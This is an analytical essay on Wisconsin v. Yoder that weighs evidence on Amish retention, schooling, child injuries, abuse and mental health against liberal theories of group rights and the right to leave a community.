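Most Amish children never have to make up the missing years of school, because they stay Amish. Elizabethtown College estimates that 85 percent or more join the church as young adults. Justice White worried about the rest. The Amish population doubles about every twenty years and about half of it is under twenty, which implies that nearly 8,000 young people turn eighteen each year. If 15 percent of them leave, a rough estimate is more than a thousand leavers a year.

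### How many stay

Most of what researchers know about how many Amish children stay Amish as adults comes from church directories. The Amish compile these for their own use, listing households, births, marriages and often occupations. The demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff built a database from 71 directories published between 2009 and 2020. It holds 263,158 people, about 90 percent of the Amish at the time, according to Amish America's *Study*. Anderson told Penn State in an interview that about 85 percent stay, that even fewer people seem to have left recently, and that those who do leave tend to stay close to Amish populations. Some of those who leave may live much as their parents do, except that they own a car, and may never feel the lack of a high school education.

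Hardly anyone joins the Amish from outside. Anderson and Thiehoff found 154 adult converts in nearly a century, not counting people from closely related plain churches. Someone like Emily, the suburban eighteen-year-old, is very unlikely to become Amish.

The share of children who leave the Amish has fallen substantially. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 directory to trace 3,768 adult children from 674 families in the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio. Overall, 8.3 percent were no longer Amish, but the rate varied widely with age.

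| Born | Turned fourteen | Sons who left | Daughters who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 1942–1951 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 1952–1961 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 1962–1971 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 1972–1981 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Greksa and Korbin's figures probably overstate a little how many children left the Amish. When parents gave no status for a child and the directory did not list that child, they counted the child as having left, although some may have been living in another Amish settlement. However, the youngest group was only 25 to 35 years old, so a few more may have left since. Greksa and Korbin also could not separate people who left before baptism from those who left after it and faced shunning.

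The rate had already dropped from about 31 percent to 11 percent among children who turned fourteen before the Court decided *Yoder*. The decision therefore may not explain the rate in the last row, even though those children turned fourteen in the year of the ruling or soon after.

The table also helps resolve the disagreement between Burger and White over whether the Amish were losing members. About one in nine of the Geauga children who turned fourteen in the decade before *Yoder* later left, as did about one in six of those ten years older. Other settlements lost more. Greksa and Korbin cite a study of a small, quarrelling settlement in Illinois that lost half its young adults between 1936 and 1966, although it covered only 36 families. So White seems to have been right that many children left, but Amish families were large enough for the church to keep growing.

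Greksa and Korbin suggest two reasons why fewer Amish leave now. One is that the outside world has changed so much faster than the Amish that the contrast has strengthened Amish identity. The other is that young people who meet more outsiders at work can compare the two ways of life, and prefer their own. They did not test either idea. The figures fit equally well with another explanation, that fewer may leave because leaving now puts them at a greater disadvantage in finding work. In 1950 a young man who left with eight grades of schooling had plenty of neighbours with no more than that. By 1985 a young man with the same schooling was competing for jobs with high-school graduates.

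Stricter Amish affiliations also keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 percent, the Old Order 86 percent, and the more relaxed New Order 60 percent. Consistent with this, *Amish Population Pyramids* (2022) finds from the ages of members in the 2010 directory for Holmes County, Ohio, that the two stricter affiliations are growing fast and the New Order slowly.

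All three groups have the same exemption, so it cannot explain a gap of 37 percentage points in retention. Stricter churches may offer closer fellowship that makes members want to stay, or their children may fear the outside world more because they have seen less of it. New Order children may also find it easier to leave if there is a Mennonite church nearby that allows cars and telephones. Retention figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so a rate of 85 or 97 percent doesn't prove that Amish children are content.

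### Eight grades of school

An Amish school usually has one or two rooms and is taught by a young Amish woman who left school after eighth grade. She teaches reading, spelling, arithmetic and penmanship in English, some geography and history, and enough German to read the Bible. She teaches little or no science.

John Hostetler, the expert witness in *Yoder*, reported in *Amish Society* that pupils in Amish schools scored higher than pupils in rural public schools on tests of spelling, word usage and arithmetic. They scored about the same in comprehension and lower in vocabulary. These are good results for children whose second language is English, and they count against the fear that such schools leave children "intellectually stultified", in White's phrase.

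But those scores are about half a century old, and the comparison was with rural schools of that time. They also cover only what Amish schools set out to teach. A girl can be excellent at long division at thirteen and have no idea that she would have been good at chemistry. The scores therefore can't show whether Amish schooling meets Dietrich's standard, under which a child should have some chance to discover a gift.

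### Work after the farm

Burger pictured the children growing up to be farmers, but many did not. In Geauga, farmers fell from 31 percent of male household heads in 1973 to 17 percent in 1993, according to Greksa and Korbin. The number of farmers hardly changed, from 260 to 269, while the settlement grew. By 1993 a third of the men worked in factories or the lumber industry and another quarter in construction. The church used to excommunicate men for taking factory jobs. An Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres of decent land, while a wage labourer needs only two to four, for the horses.

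In Geauga, farming families were about as likely to have a child leave the Amish as families in factory, lumber or construction work. At least one child had left in 15 percent of farming families, 13 percent of factory and lumber families and 12 percent of construction families. The exception was a miscellaneous group of fathers with unusual or unclear occupations, at 42 percent. An earlier study in Lancaster had found the children of non-farmers 5.7 times more likely to leave than the children of farmers, and people inside and outside the church had expected the loss of farming to drive young people away.

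The shift away from farming matters for the argument about schooling, because Burger had farm training in mind. A boy whose father frames houses on a construction crew also learns a trade, one that outsiders pay for, so he would be better placed than a farmer's son if he left the community. But he is already in the ordinary labour market, where the lack of a diploma can keep him out of the better jobs.

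Income is harder to establish. The directories show that a farmer's son now runs a cabinet shop, but not what he earns. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* reports on a conference paper by Matthew Conrad, who analysed directories covering 37,000 households in Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2020. He found families of six to eight children, with the largest among the very strict Swartzentruber Amish, so even a good wage has to support many people.

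The American Community Survey, a large official household survey, asks about earnings and schooling but not religion. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) tried to identify Amish respondents by combinations of three clues: speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, having no household telephone, and farming. This is a sensible way to study birth rates, but it could mislead on income, because the telephone and farming clues pick out traditional households more readily than those that have moved into business. A former member with a telephone and an office job would be even harder to find.

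### Injuries, and the 2004 change in federal law

In *Injuries among Amish children* (2019), Strotmeyer, Koff and colleagues reviewed the records of 183 Amish children aged twelve or under treated at a Pittsburgh trauma centre between 2005 and 2015. Falls caused 43 percent of the injuries, animals 15 percent and buggies 13 percent. Horses had kicked 20 of the 28 children hurt by animals. Two children died, one from a gunshot and one from a blow to the head. Nearly all the rest went home, after a median stay of two days.

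Some of the falls were through hay holes, openings in a barn's upper floor through which farmers drop hay to the animals. *Pediatric Traumatic Injuries Due to Agrarian Hay-Hole Falls* reports that the victims in its series were 4.8 years old on average and suggests that many were playing rather than working. Amish safety committees in Pennsylvania have helped distribute covers for the holes, and families have used them.

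The Pittsburgh figures come from one hospital that treats unusually serious cases. They don't include a rate per thousand children, so we cannot tell from them how much more dangerous an Amish childhood is than another rural one. They also cover the wrong ages for judging *Yoder*, because the exemption only changes where children are after about fourteen. A toddler who falls through a hay hole would have been at home regardless of the school-leaving age.

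Those teenagers increasingly face danger in workshops. Federal law lets parents put their own children to work on a family farm with few restrictions, but it bars anyone under sixteen from manufacturing jobs and anyone under eighteen from operating power-driven woodworking machines. When Amish fathers left farming for sawmills and furniture shops, their sons could no longer legally join them at work at fourteen.

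In January 2004, Congress amended the Fair Labor Standards Act to let some people aged fourteen to seventeen work in places where machines process wood. The amendment covers those whom a statute or court order excuses from school beyond eighth grade. An adult relative or an adult of the same faith must supervise them, and they may not operate the machines or help to operate them. A barrier or enough distance must protect them from flying debris, and they must wear protective equipment against noise and sawdust.

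The amendment extends *Yoder* by making the exemption from school a qualification for jobs that are illegal for other teenagers. Its conditions are sensible as written, but a fifteen-year-old who sweeps up beside a saw has to stay away from it all day, and the person responsible for keeping him away may be an uncle who needs help with the work. The hospital figures stop at age twelve, so they can't be used to judge how well the conditions work.

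The Amish do well on one broad measure of health, life expectancy. Anderson told Penn State that it averages 81.2 years, a few years more than for other Americans. Horses and saws still put Amish children at risk, but the figure is evidence against calling an Amish upbringing generally disastrous for physical health. The recent measles deaths in Pennsylvania stem from a different exemption.

### Sexual abuse

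The most serious allegation about Amish childhood concerns sexual abuse that churches handled themselves. In a 2020 investigation for *Cosmopolitan*, published in partnership with Type Investigations, the journalist Sarah McClure identified 52 official cases of child sexual abuse among the Amish in seven states over about two decades. Some of the nearly three dozen Amish people she interviewed described churches that made an offender confess, shunned him for a few weeks and then expected everyone, including the victim, to forgive him.

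Reporting of this kind can show that abuse occurs in many places and that some churches have kept it from the police, but not how common it is. The 52 cases are only those that reached officials, and a community that handles abuse internally will produce few official cases however much abuse there is. People who agree to talk to a reporter about abuse are also not a representative sample of the Amish. This evidence therefore does not show whether Amish children are at more or less risk than non-Amish children nearby.

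American states require teachers to report suspected abuse, and a student at a public high school sees several teachers every day. A girl who has only had an Amish teacher and leaves school at fourteen may never be alone with an adult from outside her church. Two more years of school would give some victims a person to tell, but would come too late for those whose abuse began in early childhood.

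### Mental health and satisfaction

The best-known study of Amish happiness was published in 2005 by Robert Biswas-Diener, Joar Vittersø and Ed Diener. They questioned 358 people in three societies that live without much modern technology: the Amish, the Maasai of Kenya and the Inughuit of Greenland. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Biswas-Diener et al. (2005)*, the Amish filled in written questionnaires in English at home, with an investigator available to help. All three groups scored above neutral on average. The Amish were very satisfied with their social lives and less satisfied with themselves.

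That last result may reflect modesty more than unhappiness, since members of a church that preaches humility are unlikely to give themselves the highest ratings. Biswas-Diener also gained access partly because Diener is a common Amish surname, so the sample was not random.

Others have used these scores to rank the Amish against modern societies. Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?* (2018) pointed out that the original researchers had made no formal comparison, and traced one such ranking to a book in which Biswas-Diener put the Amish scores beside those from an older study of other populations.

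*Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* (Miller, Yost and colleagues, 2019) reports a postal survey of randomly sampled households in three Amish and two Old Order Mennonite settlements, to which 682 adults replied. Only 12.7 percent reported any days of poor mental health, compared with 35 percent of Pennsylvania adults. Between 6 and 10 percent of the Amish said a doctor had told them they had anxiety, depression or bipolar disorder, compared with 20 percent statewide.

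The Amish reported being less satisfied with their lives than other Pennsylvanians. About 80 percent of Amish respondents in Lancaster and Mifflin counties and 65 percent in Somerset County said they were satisfied or very satisfied, compared with 94 percent statewide. Miller and colleagues stress in their text how satisfied their respondents were, and the comparison with the state appears only in their tables.

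The survey's weaknesses affect both results. About half of recipients answered the questionnaire, but less than a third did in Mifflin County. The state figure for satisfaction came from a different survey several years earlier. Respondents may also have had fewer diagnoses because they saw doctors less often, since only 38 percent of those in Somerset said they would probably go to one with a mental health problem. Defenders of the Amish can attribute the low satisfaction to humility, but by the same reasoning, reticence might partly explain why respondents reported fewer bad days.

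Kvarta, Bruce and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple dimensions of stress vs. genetic effects on depression*, came closer to testing whether Amish rules make people unhappy. They studied 439 Old Order Amish and Mennonites aged 12 to 81, of whom 120 had a history of depression. They used a fifteen-item questionnaire to ask how well people fitted in and whether following church rules restricted their "personal desires and values". Younger people reported more of this strain. The strain was associated with slightly higher general stress, but the researchers did not find a significant link with symptoms of depression in either group.

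This is mildly reassuring. But Kvarta and colleagues were studying genes, so they recruited many of their subjects from families with psychiatric illness, and their figures do not measure how common depression is among the Amish. They also studied people who were still part of these communities, and those who found the rules unbearable had probably left.

*The cultural and religious complexities of Amish-focused mental health conditions research* (2023), a review, concludes that findings on Amish mental health are inconsistent or hard to generalise, and that researchers still dispute whether the standard questionnaires work for the Amish. Miller and colleagues mention one earlier study that found more depression among the Amish than in the general population, and another that found less.

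### Those who leave

This evidence provides little information about people who leave the Amish, who have the best claim to have lost something through the exemption. A directory may record that a son is no longer Amish, but not whether he finished school or found decent work.

In Geauga, the people who left the Amish were concentrated in certain families. Only 22 percent of families with adult children had any who left, and 22 families accounted for 37 percent of all the leavers. If the first child left, at least one younger sibling followed in 60 percent of families, compared with 15 percent if the first child stayed. Greksa and Korbin suggest that an older brother or sister who has left gives the younger ones a clearer idea of what leaving involves. They also point out that siblings may be reacting to the same unhappy home. If the first explanation is even partly right, some people who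 stay would have left if they had known someone who could show them how.

People who leave the Amish and want to go to college usually have to pass a high-school equivalency exam first. Saloma Miller Furlong, who grew up Amish in Ohio and wrote the memoir *Why I Left the Amish*, graduated from Smith College in middle age. Torah Bontrager left home at fifteen and later took a degree at Columbia University. Their examples show that an eighth-grade education does not permanently rule out college. But both women are exceptional, and memoirs probably overrepresent successful leavers, because people who give up on the exam rarely write them.

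Bontrager later founded the Amish Heritage Foundation, which campaigns to overturn *Yoder*. She argues that the decision deprives Amish children of an education that other American children can take for granted. A campaign by former members carries weight that a law professor's article does not, because they were once the children on whose behalf Douglas dissented. But it also attracts the people with the strongest grievances, and former members who are content probably would not join.

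Even if the campaigners got *Yoder* overturned, less would change than they might hope, because states would be allowed, but not required, to force Amish teenagers into high school. Kansas wrote its own exemption four years before the decision, and legislators who sympathize with their Amish voters, or who remember the photographs from Iowa, could keep such laws in place.

### Why the evidence does not settle it

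Comparing people who stayed with people who left cannot show how an Amish upbringing affects children, because leavers choose to go. If former Amish earned less than their neighbours, the cause might be poor schooling, a break with their families, or whatever unhappiness drove them out. If they earned more, it might only mean that the boldest leave.

Comparing the Amish with other Americans does not isolate the effect of two fewer years of school either, because the groups also differ in religion, family size, diet, drinking and much else. That would require people who grew up Amish in every other respect but went to high school. There are few such people, because the church forbids high school and a family that allows it is probably already leaving the church.

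The satisfaction surveys are also limited because people tend to judge their lives against the lives they can imagine, and a woman who has never met a biologist won't regret not being one. Critics of the Amish rely heavily on this argument, perhaps too heavily. Many Amish men work beside outsiders in factories, and many Amish women take jobs outside the community before they marry, so they know that other people drive cars and get divorced. They are less likely to know what it is like to be good at physics, because people mostly find that out at school.

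Researchers could get better evidence by studying people who grew up before 1972, when some states enforced school attendance to sixteen against the Amish and others did not. They could compare people from similar settlements on either side of a state line, including those who later left the Amish. These people are now about seventy or older, so a study would have to start soon. For today's teenagers, a state that paid for leavers to catch up could award places by lottery if too many applied, and follow both the winners and the losers for ten years. That would show whether leavers can catch up with help, and how far they fall behind without it.

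## Whether a liberal state should accommodate communities that discourage individual choice

Better evidence about people who leave the Amish would not end the argument over *Yoder*. Suppose a ten-year study found that most leavers catch up with their neighbours by the age of thirty. Some liberals would still object that the state had let parents keep teenagers from learning how other people live. If most leavers never caught up, other liberals would still say that a free society must let religious groups raise their children as they see fit. ("Liberal" has its philosophical sense here, which takes in many American conservatives. It means someone who wants a government that protects individual freedom and has limited powers of its own.)

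The political theorist William Galston traces this split to two strands of liberal thought. According to *Two Concepts of Liberalism in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence*, he associates one with autonomy, or "individual self-direction", and the other with diversity. A state that puts autonomy first tries to raise people who examine their own beliefs. Galston prefers what he calls the diversity state, which lets people live by beliefs they have never examined, as long as they leave others in peace.

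### Galston's case for leaving groups alone

Galston explained his book *Liberal Pluralism* to an audience in Washington, and Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002) is the transcript. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. Human goods are real but of many kinds, and no single ranking of them holds for everybody. Galston takes this idea, value pluralism, from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.
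2. The state therefore has no reason that everyone must accept for ranking a self-chosen life above a life of obedience to tradition.
3. The state is also only one authority among several. Parents, churches and voluntary associations have an authority of their own.
4. People and the groups they form have a strong claim to live by their deepest convictions about what gives life value. Galston calls this expressive liberty.
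5. Anyone who wants the state to interfere with a group must therefore show that individual safety or civic order requires it, or that the group oppresses its members.
6. Discouraging independent choice is not enough to show any of these things.

He concludes that the state should aim at the "maximum feasible accommodation" of diversity. (The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further and would ask little of a group except that it let its members leave.)

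Most people already accept the third step in some cases. American law forbids employers to discriminate against women, but hardly anyone wants the government to make the Catholic Church ordain women.

The first two steps are shakier. The political theorist Stephen Macedo, who spoke after Galston, said that value pluralism shows that values conflict but not how to weigh them, so it cannot justify a standing presumption in favour of one side. The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, denying that it creates any presumption in favour of liberty. They seem to be right. If nobody can rank autonomy above tradition for everyone, nobody can rank expressive liberty above autonomy either, so promoting autonomy would be one of several reasonable choices for a legislature.

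Nicholas Wolterstorff, a philosopher of religion who shares most of Galston's politics, pointed out that many Jews, Christians and Muslims would reject the first step of Galston's argument because they believe that a right relationship with God is the highest good for everyone. The Amish presumably would too, so Galston defends them with a premise they consider false.

Galston's conclusion can be defended without value pluralism. His 1999 article, *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*, relies on American constitutional law. He reads *Meyer*, *Pierce* and *Yoder* as dividing authority over children between the state, which may set minimum standards of education, and parents, who have a wide choice of how to meet them. He also notes that nineteenth-century Protestants feared that Catholic immigrants would undermine democracy, and that Catholics soon became some of the most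 loyal citizens. He warns that a state which asks more of its citizens must interfere more in their private lives. His extreme case is Rousseau's story of a Spartan mother who hears that her five sons have died in battle, and cares only whether Sparta won.

Burger used a weaker argument when he praised the Amish for exemplifying "the diversity we profess to admire and encourage". Outsiders may well enjoy living in a country that includes the Amish. But *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* quotes the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who doubts that such diffuse benefits to society can justify sacrifices by particular people, who in this case would be children.

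### The case for teaching every child to choose

The political theorist Amy Gutmann argues in *Democratic Education* (1987) that a child belongs no more to her parents than to the state. Even parents who know the best way to live, she writes, have no right to impose it on their child "at the cost of depriving her of the capacity to choose a good life". The philosopher Eamonn Callan worries in *Creating Citizens* (1997) about servility, the condition of an adult who cannot seriously question what her parents taught her. He takes parents' interests seriously, because raising children is among the most important things many people do, but he denies that this entitles them to bring up a servile adult.

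Their case, with some differences between them smoothed over, looks like this:

1. A child is a separate person who will one day have to direct her own life.
2. She will also be able to vote, and so to share in making laws that bind people unlike her.
3. For both purposes she must be able to examine what her parents taught her and to understand people who learned something else.
4. She is unlikely to learn this unless she meets other beliefs and hears someone present them fairly.
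5. Some parents will prevent this if they can.
6. The state may therefore require an education that provides it, even if her parents object on religious grounds.

Macedo accepts the conclusion but relies mainly on the second step. According to Van Norden (1995), in *Van Norden Reviews Macedo*, Macedo separates a liberalism that recommends autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life from one confined to politics, and he defends only the political kind. On this view, a nun who has given up her will to her order can be a good citizen as long as she respects the rights of people who have not. Gutmann has replied that the distinction makes little difference in a classroom, because a pupil who learns to weigh arguments about a law can use the same skills on her religion.

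The fourth step is an empirical claim, and Galston cites evidence against a strong version of it. The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady found that fundamentalist churches teach political skills to members with little money or education. Alan Wolfe found that middle-class religious conservatives strongly support tolerance. Galston infers that a group can be internally undemocratic and still produce decent democrats.

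That may be true of churches whose members work, argue and vote alongside everyone else, but it applies less to the Amish, who avoid most of this. In the Washington discussion, Macedo made a related point about Catholic schools, which Galston had praised for their civic results. He called them "too easy" an example, because no one has to choose between civic values and diversity when a school makes better citizens than the public system does.

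### Mozert v. Hawkins

In *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), the parents wanted far less than the Amish did. The case began in 1983, when fundamentalist Christian families in Hawkins County, Tennessee, objected to the public schools' reading textbooks for first to eighth grade. According to Macedo's book chapter *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, the parents complained about evolution, disrespect for parents and the idea that any belief in the supernatural was enough for salvation. They also objected to the books' even-handedness about religion. If their children had to learn about other religions, the parents wanted them to learn that those religions were false.

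The parents asked only that their children skip the reading class. They would teach reading at home, and the children would attend all their other lessons and take the same state tests as everyone else. Some schools agreed to a similar arrangement at first, but within a few weeks the county board made the reading textbooks compulsory and suspended children who refused to use them.

A federal trial judge eventually ruled for the parents and let the children spend the reading period in the library or study hall. He noted that the state had approved other readers, some of which the parents would apparently have accepted. The appeals court reversed his decision. Judge Lively reasoned that exposing a child to ideas does not burden her religion if the school does not require her to profess them or do something her faith forbids. Judge Danny Boggs also voted to reverse, out of judicial restraint,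 but he thought the burden was real. He compared the programme to making Catholic pupils read books their church had prohibited.

The parents should have won under Galston's standard. The state's clearest interest was in literacy, and its own tests would have shown whether the children could read. The parents would also have a much better chance in court today, after *Mahmoud*, the Maryland storybook case.

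Macedo agrees with Boggs that the reading textbooks interfered with the parents' ability to pass on their religion, but he sides with the school board. He argues that children of different faiths have to learn to see one another as fellow citizens, and that they cannot do so without learning what the others believe. In his view, the families were asking to be excused from the part of a common education that makes it civic.

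What happened to the suspended children counts against him. Some moved to Christian schools, some learned at home and some transferred out of the county. Others went back to their old schools because their families lacked the money or the will to do anything else. The board refused to excuse the children from one class, and so drove several of them out of schools where they would have sat beside children of other faiths all day. It could reply that excusing them from reading might have led to requests about history or science, and that a school can run only so many separate lessons. But the board could have granted this request and refused a later one that required too many.

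### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Kymlicka sorts such claims into external protections and internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, and he supports them because they let people keep up their way of life if they want to. Internal restrictions let a group limit its own members' freedom, and he opposes them because they "impose a duty on people to maintain their way of life". The Ottoman Empire allowed Muslims, Christians and Jews to govern themselves and impose religious law on their own members, which Kymlicka considers a kind of toleration, but not a liberal one.

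Some Amish exemptions protect the community without restricting anyone. Minnesota, for example, let Amish drivers use reflective tape instead of an orange triangle, which freed them from a rule that other people had made. The exemption from high school protects a small church from a majority's school law, but it also limits what Frieda Yoder may learn.

One way to classify an exemption is to ask whether the person it affects could decline it. An Amish driver who is exempt from displaying the orange triangle can still choose to display one, although he may have to answer to his church for it. A girl of fourteen can hardly enrol in high school against her parents' wishes. The school exemption therefore looks much more like an internal restriction, and Kymlicka treats it as one.

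He and the political theorist Raphael Cohen-Almagor criticised *Yoder* on these grounds in 2000. They argued that the majority had understood religious freedom as a group's ability to live by its doctrine, when a liberal court should have protected each person's ability to form and revise religious beliefs. They said the Court never systematically asked whether this limit on schooling met that standard, though they did not say that every such limit fails it.

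Kymlicka distinguishes the existence of a culture from its character, and gives the example of England, which was still recognisably England after it relaxed its laws on homosexuality. This distinction is less helpful when a group can survive only by restricting its members. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* objects that some changes of character may destroy a small community. Nobody knows whether high school would have changed the Amish or gradually ended them. If it would have ended them, Kymlicka's principle still seems to favour the child, since he values cultures for the choices they give their members. Many people who like his principle in the abstract would hesitate to apply it in that case.

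### Partial citizenship

Macedo opposed the Tennessee parents but supported the Court in *Yoder*. He wrote in 1995 that the Amish are in some ways poor liberal citizens, but "do not wholly tyrannize over their children and they keep to themselves". *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right* adds that fundamentalist Protestants are far more numerous and powerful than the Amish, and are active in politics.

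Jeff Spinner-Halev, another political theorist, developed this idea into a theory in *The Boundaries of Citizenship* (1994), which calls the Amish partial citizens. They obey most laws and pay most taxes, but they seldom vote or hold office, and they refuse welfare and much else that the state offers. Voters should understand something about the people whose rights they help to decide. Because the Amish mostly stay out of such decisions, they can do less harm by not understanding others, and the state has less reason to insist on teaching them. Burger had treated the Amish as model citizens because they worked hard and obeyed the law. Spinner-Halev's description is more accurate, and it explains why the Amish might deserve more latitude than the Tennessee parents, who had national organisations behind them and votes to use.

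But the Amish withdraw from politics less completely than the theory requires. In 1961, those near Hazleton voted as a bloc on a school merger and decided the outcome for all their neighbours. The Amish also use public roads and depend on other people's vaccinations during measles outbreaks.

The theory also gives religious groups an odd incentive to ignore their fellow citizens, since doing so strengthens their claim to be left alone, while joining the school board and arguing with everyone else weakens it.

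The more serious problem is that children never agreed to the exchange. An Amish farmer who gives up political influence and public benefits, and asks the state to leave him alone in return, is bargaining for himself. If his daughter leaves at twenty, she will have the same vote as anyone else, but an education designed for people who do not vote. If about 15 percent of Amish children leave, the state cannot assume that any particular fourteen-year-old will be a partial citizen. Macedo partly concedes this when he remarks that *Yoder* and *Mozert* may not be so different in terms of the children's interests.

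Partial citizenship therefore supports exemptions that adults claim for themselves better than those they claim for their children. The 1988 rule on Social Security, which leaves the choice to each Amish employee, is a good model. A fourteen-year-old cannot make a comparable choice about high school, because she does not yet know what she would be giving up. Spinner-Halev argues for leniency on practical grounds, warning that if the state required Amish children to attend outside schools, their parents might teach them at home, where they would meet even fewer people.

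### Cohen-Almagor against Yoder, and a reply

Cohen-Almagor revisited *Yoder* in 2021 and argued that the state should intervene. He notes that the Court's opinion never uses the word "individuality" and mentions autonomy only once, in connection with religious bodies. White had assumed that most Amish children would want their parents' rural life and that eight grades would be enough for it. Cohen-Almagor replies that an education that shows children only one way of life helps create that wish. He thinks most young Amish stay partly because they do not know what else to look for.

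The sociologist Thomas Meyers found that in one settlement, pupils from Amish schools were less likely to leave the Amish than Amish pupils from public schools. But the parents who chose Amish schools may have been stricter to begin with, so the schools may not have caused the difference.

Cohen-Almagor also relies on accounts of sexual abuse, which he had not expected to find when he began his research, but he says he would favour intervention even if there were no abuse.

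His proposals are milder than his verdict. He says the state may enforce Wisconsin's attendance rule, but most of his recommendations concern the Amish schools themselves, and a state could carry out much of what he proposes without sending anyone to high school. He would let the schools keep teaching Amish history and norms, and have the state inspect them and set minimum standards of literacy and numeracy. He wants sex education, access to counsellors, and a special class for curious children and for those whose parents want them to have wider opportunities. He also asks the Amish to let children attend ordinary schools after thirteen without treating them as disloyal.

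The strongest reply to him is that public schools also form children towards one way of life. The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg made this argument about *Mozert* in her 1993 article *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*. She argued that a school that presents every religion tolerantly and objectively teaches children to see their own as one option among many, which can threaten the survival of a community that believes it has the truth. She called assimilation an "insidious cousin of totalitarianism". That is too strong a description of the Tennessee reading class in *Mozert*, but the worry is old. In 1840 Bishop Hughes of New York objected to schoolbooks that described the city's religions living peacefully together, because he feared they would make religion look like a matter of choice.

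Cohen-Almagor's reasoning about Amish children can also be applied to other children. If an 85 percent retention rate suggests that Amish schooling narrows children's choices, the fact that almost no suburban children become Amish should make us at least as suspicious of a suburban upbringing. A suburban teenager has also spent her school years among people who live much as her parents do. She has seen many possible careers, but she has probably never met an adult who thinks it is wrong to want a career.

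Macedo accepts that liberal states shape people. In *Diversity Within the Bounds of Justice*, he pleads "entirely guilty" to wanting illiberal groups to change, provided that the state does not oppress them and the values it promotes are justifiable. He admits that his earlier work was sometimes too one-sided in tone, and he now says that the usual problem is how to pursue toleration and civic education together. This is more honest than claiming that public schools are neutral, but a state that admits it is shaping children has to justify each thing it requires of them and cannot simply say that it is setting them free.

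Lessons in algebra or in how to register to vote would meet that demand more easily than two years among high school students. The Tennessee parents' offer suggests a compromise in which the community does the teaching and the state sets the tests. Sharon Garber's correspondence courses in Kansas were a similar arrangement. Gutmann and Callan could object that a girl who studies alone at home never has to talk to anyone who disagrees with her. The same is true of many homeschooled children, and every American state now allows homeschooling.

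## The right to leave a community

Chandran Kukathas thinks a community may bring up its children as it sees fit and govern its members by whatever rules it likes, as long as anyone who wants to leave may go. He would not even let the state set the tests. He first set out this view in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and developed it in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003).

Many people who have never heard of Kukathas defend the Amish with a similar argument. They say that nobody forces Amish adults to stay, so those who do must have chosen to.

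### Kukathas and the freedom to go

Kukathas pictures a free society as a chain of islands in "a sea of mutual toleration", where each island is a community with its own authority. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, traces this view to freedom of association. Kukathas argues that people who are free to associate must also be free to leave, so no community may force anyone to become or remain a member. He calls leaving "the individual's only fundamental right" and holds that all other rights either derive from it or are the community's to grant. In his view, a community cannot cancel the right by refusing to recognise it, and as long as it holds nobody by force, outsiders may not intervene to make it more liberal.

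Kukathas would give minorities no special rights, but he would let them restrict their own members. Norton (2003) points out in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that this reverses what many liberals recommend. Kukathas's theory therefore supports the Amish fathers in *Yoder* on unusual grounds. He would presumably say that they needed no exemption, because Wisconsin had no authority to dictate their children's schooling.

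Kukathas sets few conditions for being free to leave a community. Nobody may stop the person from going, so an outside authority must be able to protect her, and a wider society must be willing to take her in. She need not have any money or know much about life elsewhere. She is free to leave even if her upbringing has left her with no wish to go, because "a person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free." Nor does it matter how much she would lose by leaving, just as an executive who would lose a fortune by resigning is still free to resign.

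Kukathas admits that, under his view, some communities might leave their children illiterate or deny them ordinary medical care. He accepts this risk because he fears that, although many small authorities will do some harm, a state with the power to correct them all can do much more. The fear is reasonable, since governments have taken indigenous children from their parents in order to civilise them.

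An economist offered a milder defence in a blog post at Econlib (2010), arguing that Amish women are just as free as other American women. He found their position "objectionable, but far from awful", since an Amish bride knows what she is getting into and nobody uses violence to keep her. He then asked whether it would matter if 90 percent of people were Amish. It surely would, because a woman who left would have far fewer employers, landlords and possible husbands to choose from, even if the Amish used no more force than they do now. Her freedom depends a good deal on the society outside her community, as Kukathas himself recognised when he required that society to be open.

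### Minorities inside the minority

The legal philosopher Leslie Green pointed out in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) that every minority contains smaller ones, such as dissenters, gay people and, in terms of power, women. A gay man in an Amish district is outnumbered among the Amish, who are themselves outnumbered in Ohio. Green argued that anyone who wants to protect a small group from a large one should be equally concerned about weak people inside the small group.

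He did not think the possibility of leaving removed this concern. Most members of a religious community grew up in it, and leaving one's religion and family is frightening and painful. If someone never leaves, we cannot infer that she stayed willingly, still less that she gave up her rights by staying.

Kukathas answers that many small tyrannies are still safer than one big one. This argument has some force against a state that wants to remake communities entirely, but much less against modest protections. For example, the police can arrest a man for beating his wife on an Amish farm without changing how the rest of the community lives.

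The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who had already written about the conflict between women's equality and group rights in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, turned to the right of exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger, and learn from early childhood that a good woman obeys and looks after others. So the members with the most reason to leave tend to be the least able to, and some never imagine that a person like them could leave. Okin also thought it unfair that a woman should have to give up her family and her religion to get equal treatment. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) makes the related criticism that leaving can bring further financial and emotional distress to people who are already vulnerable.

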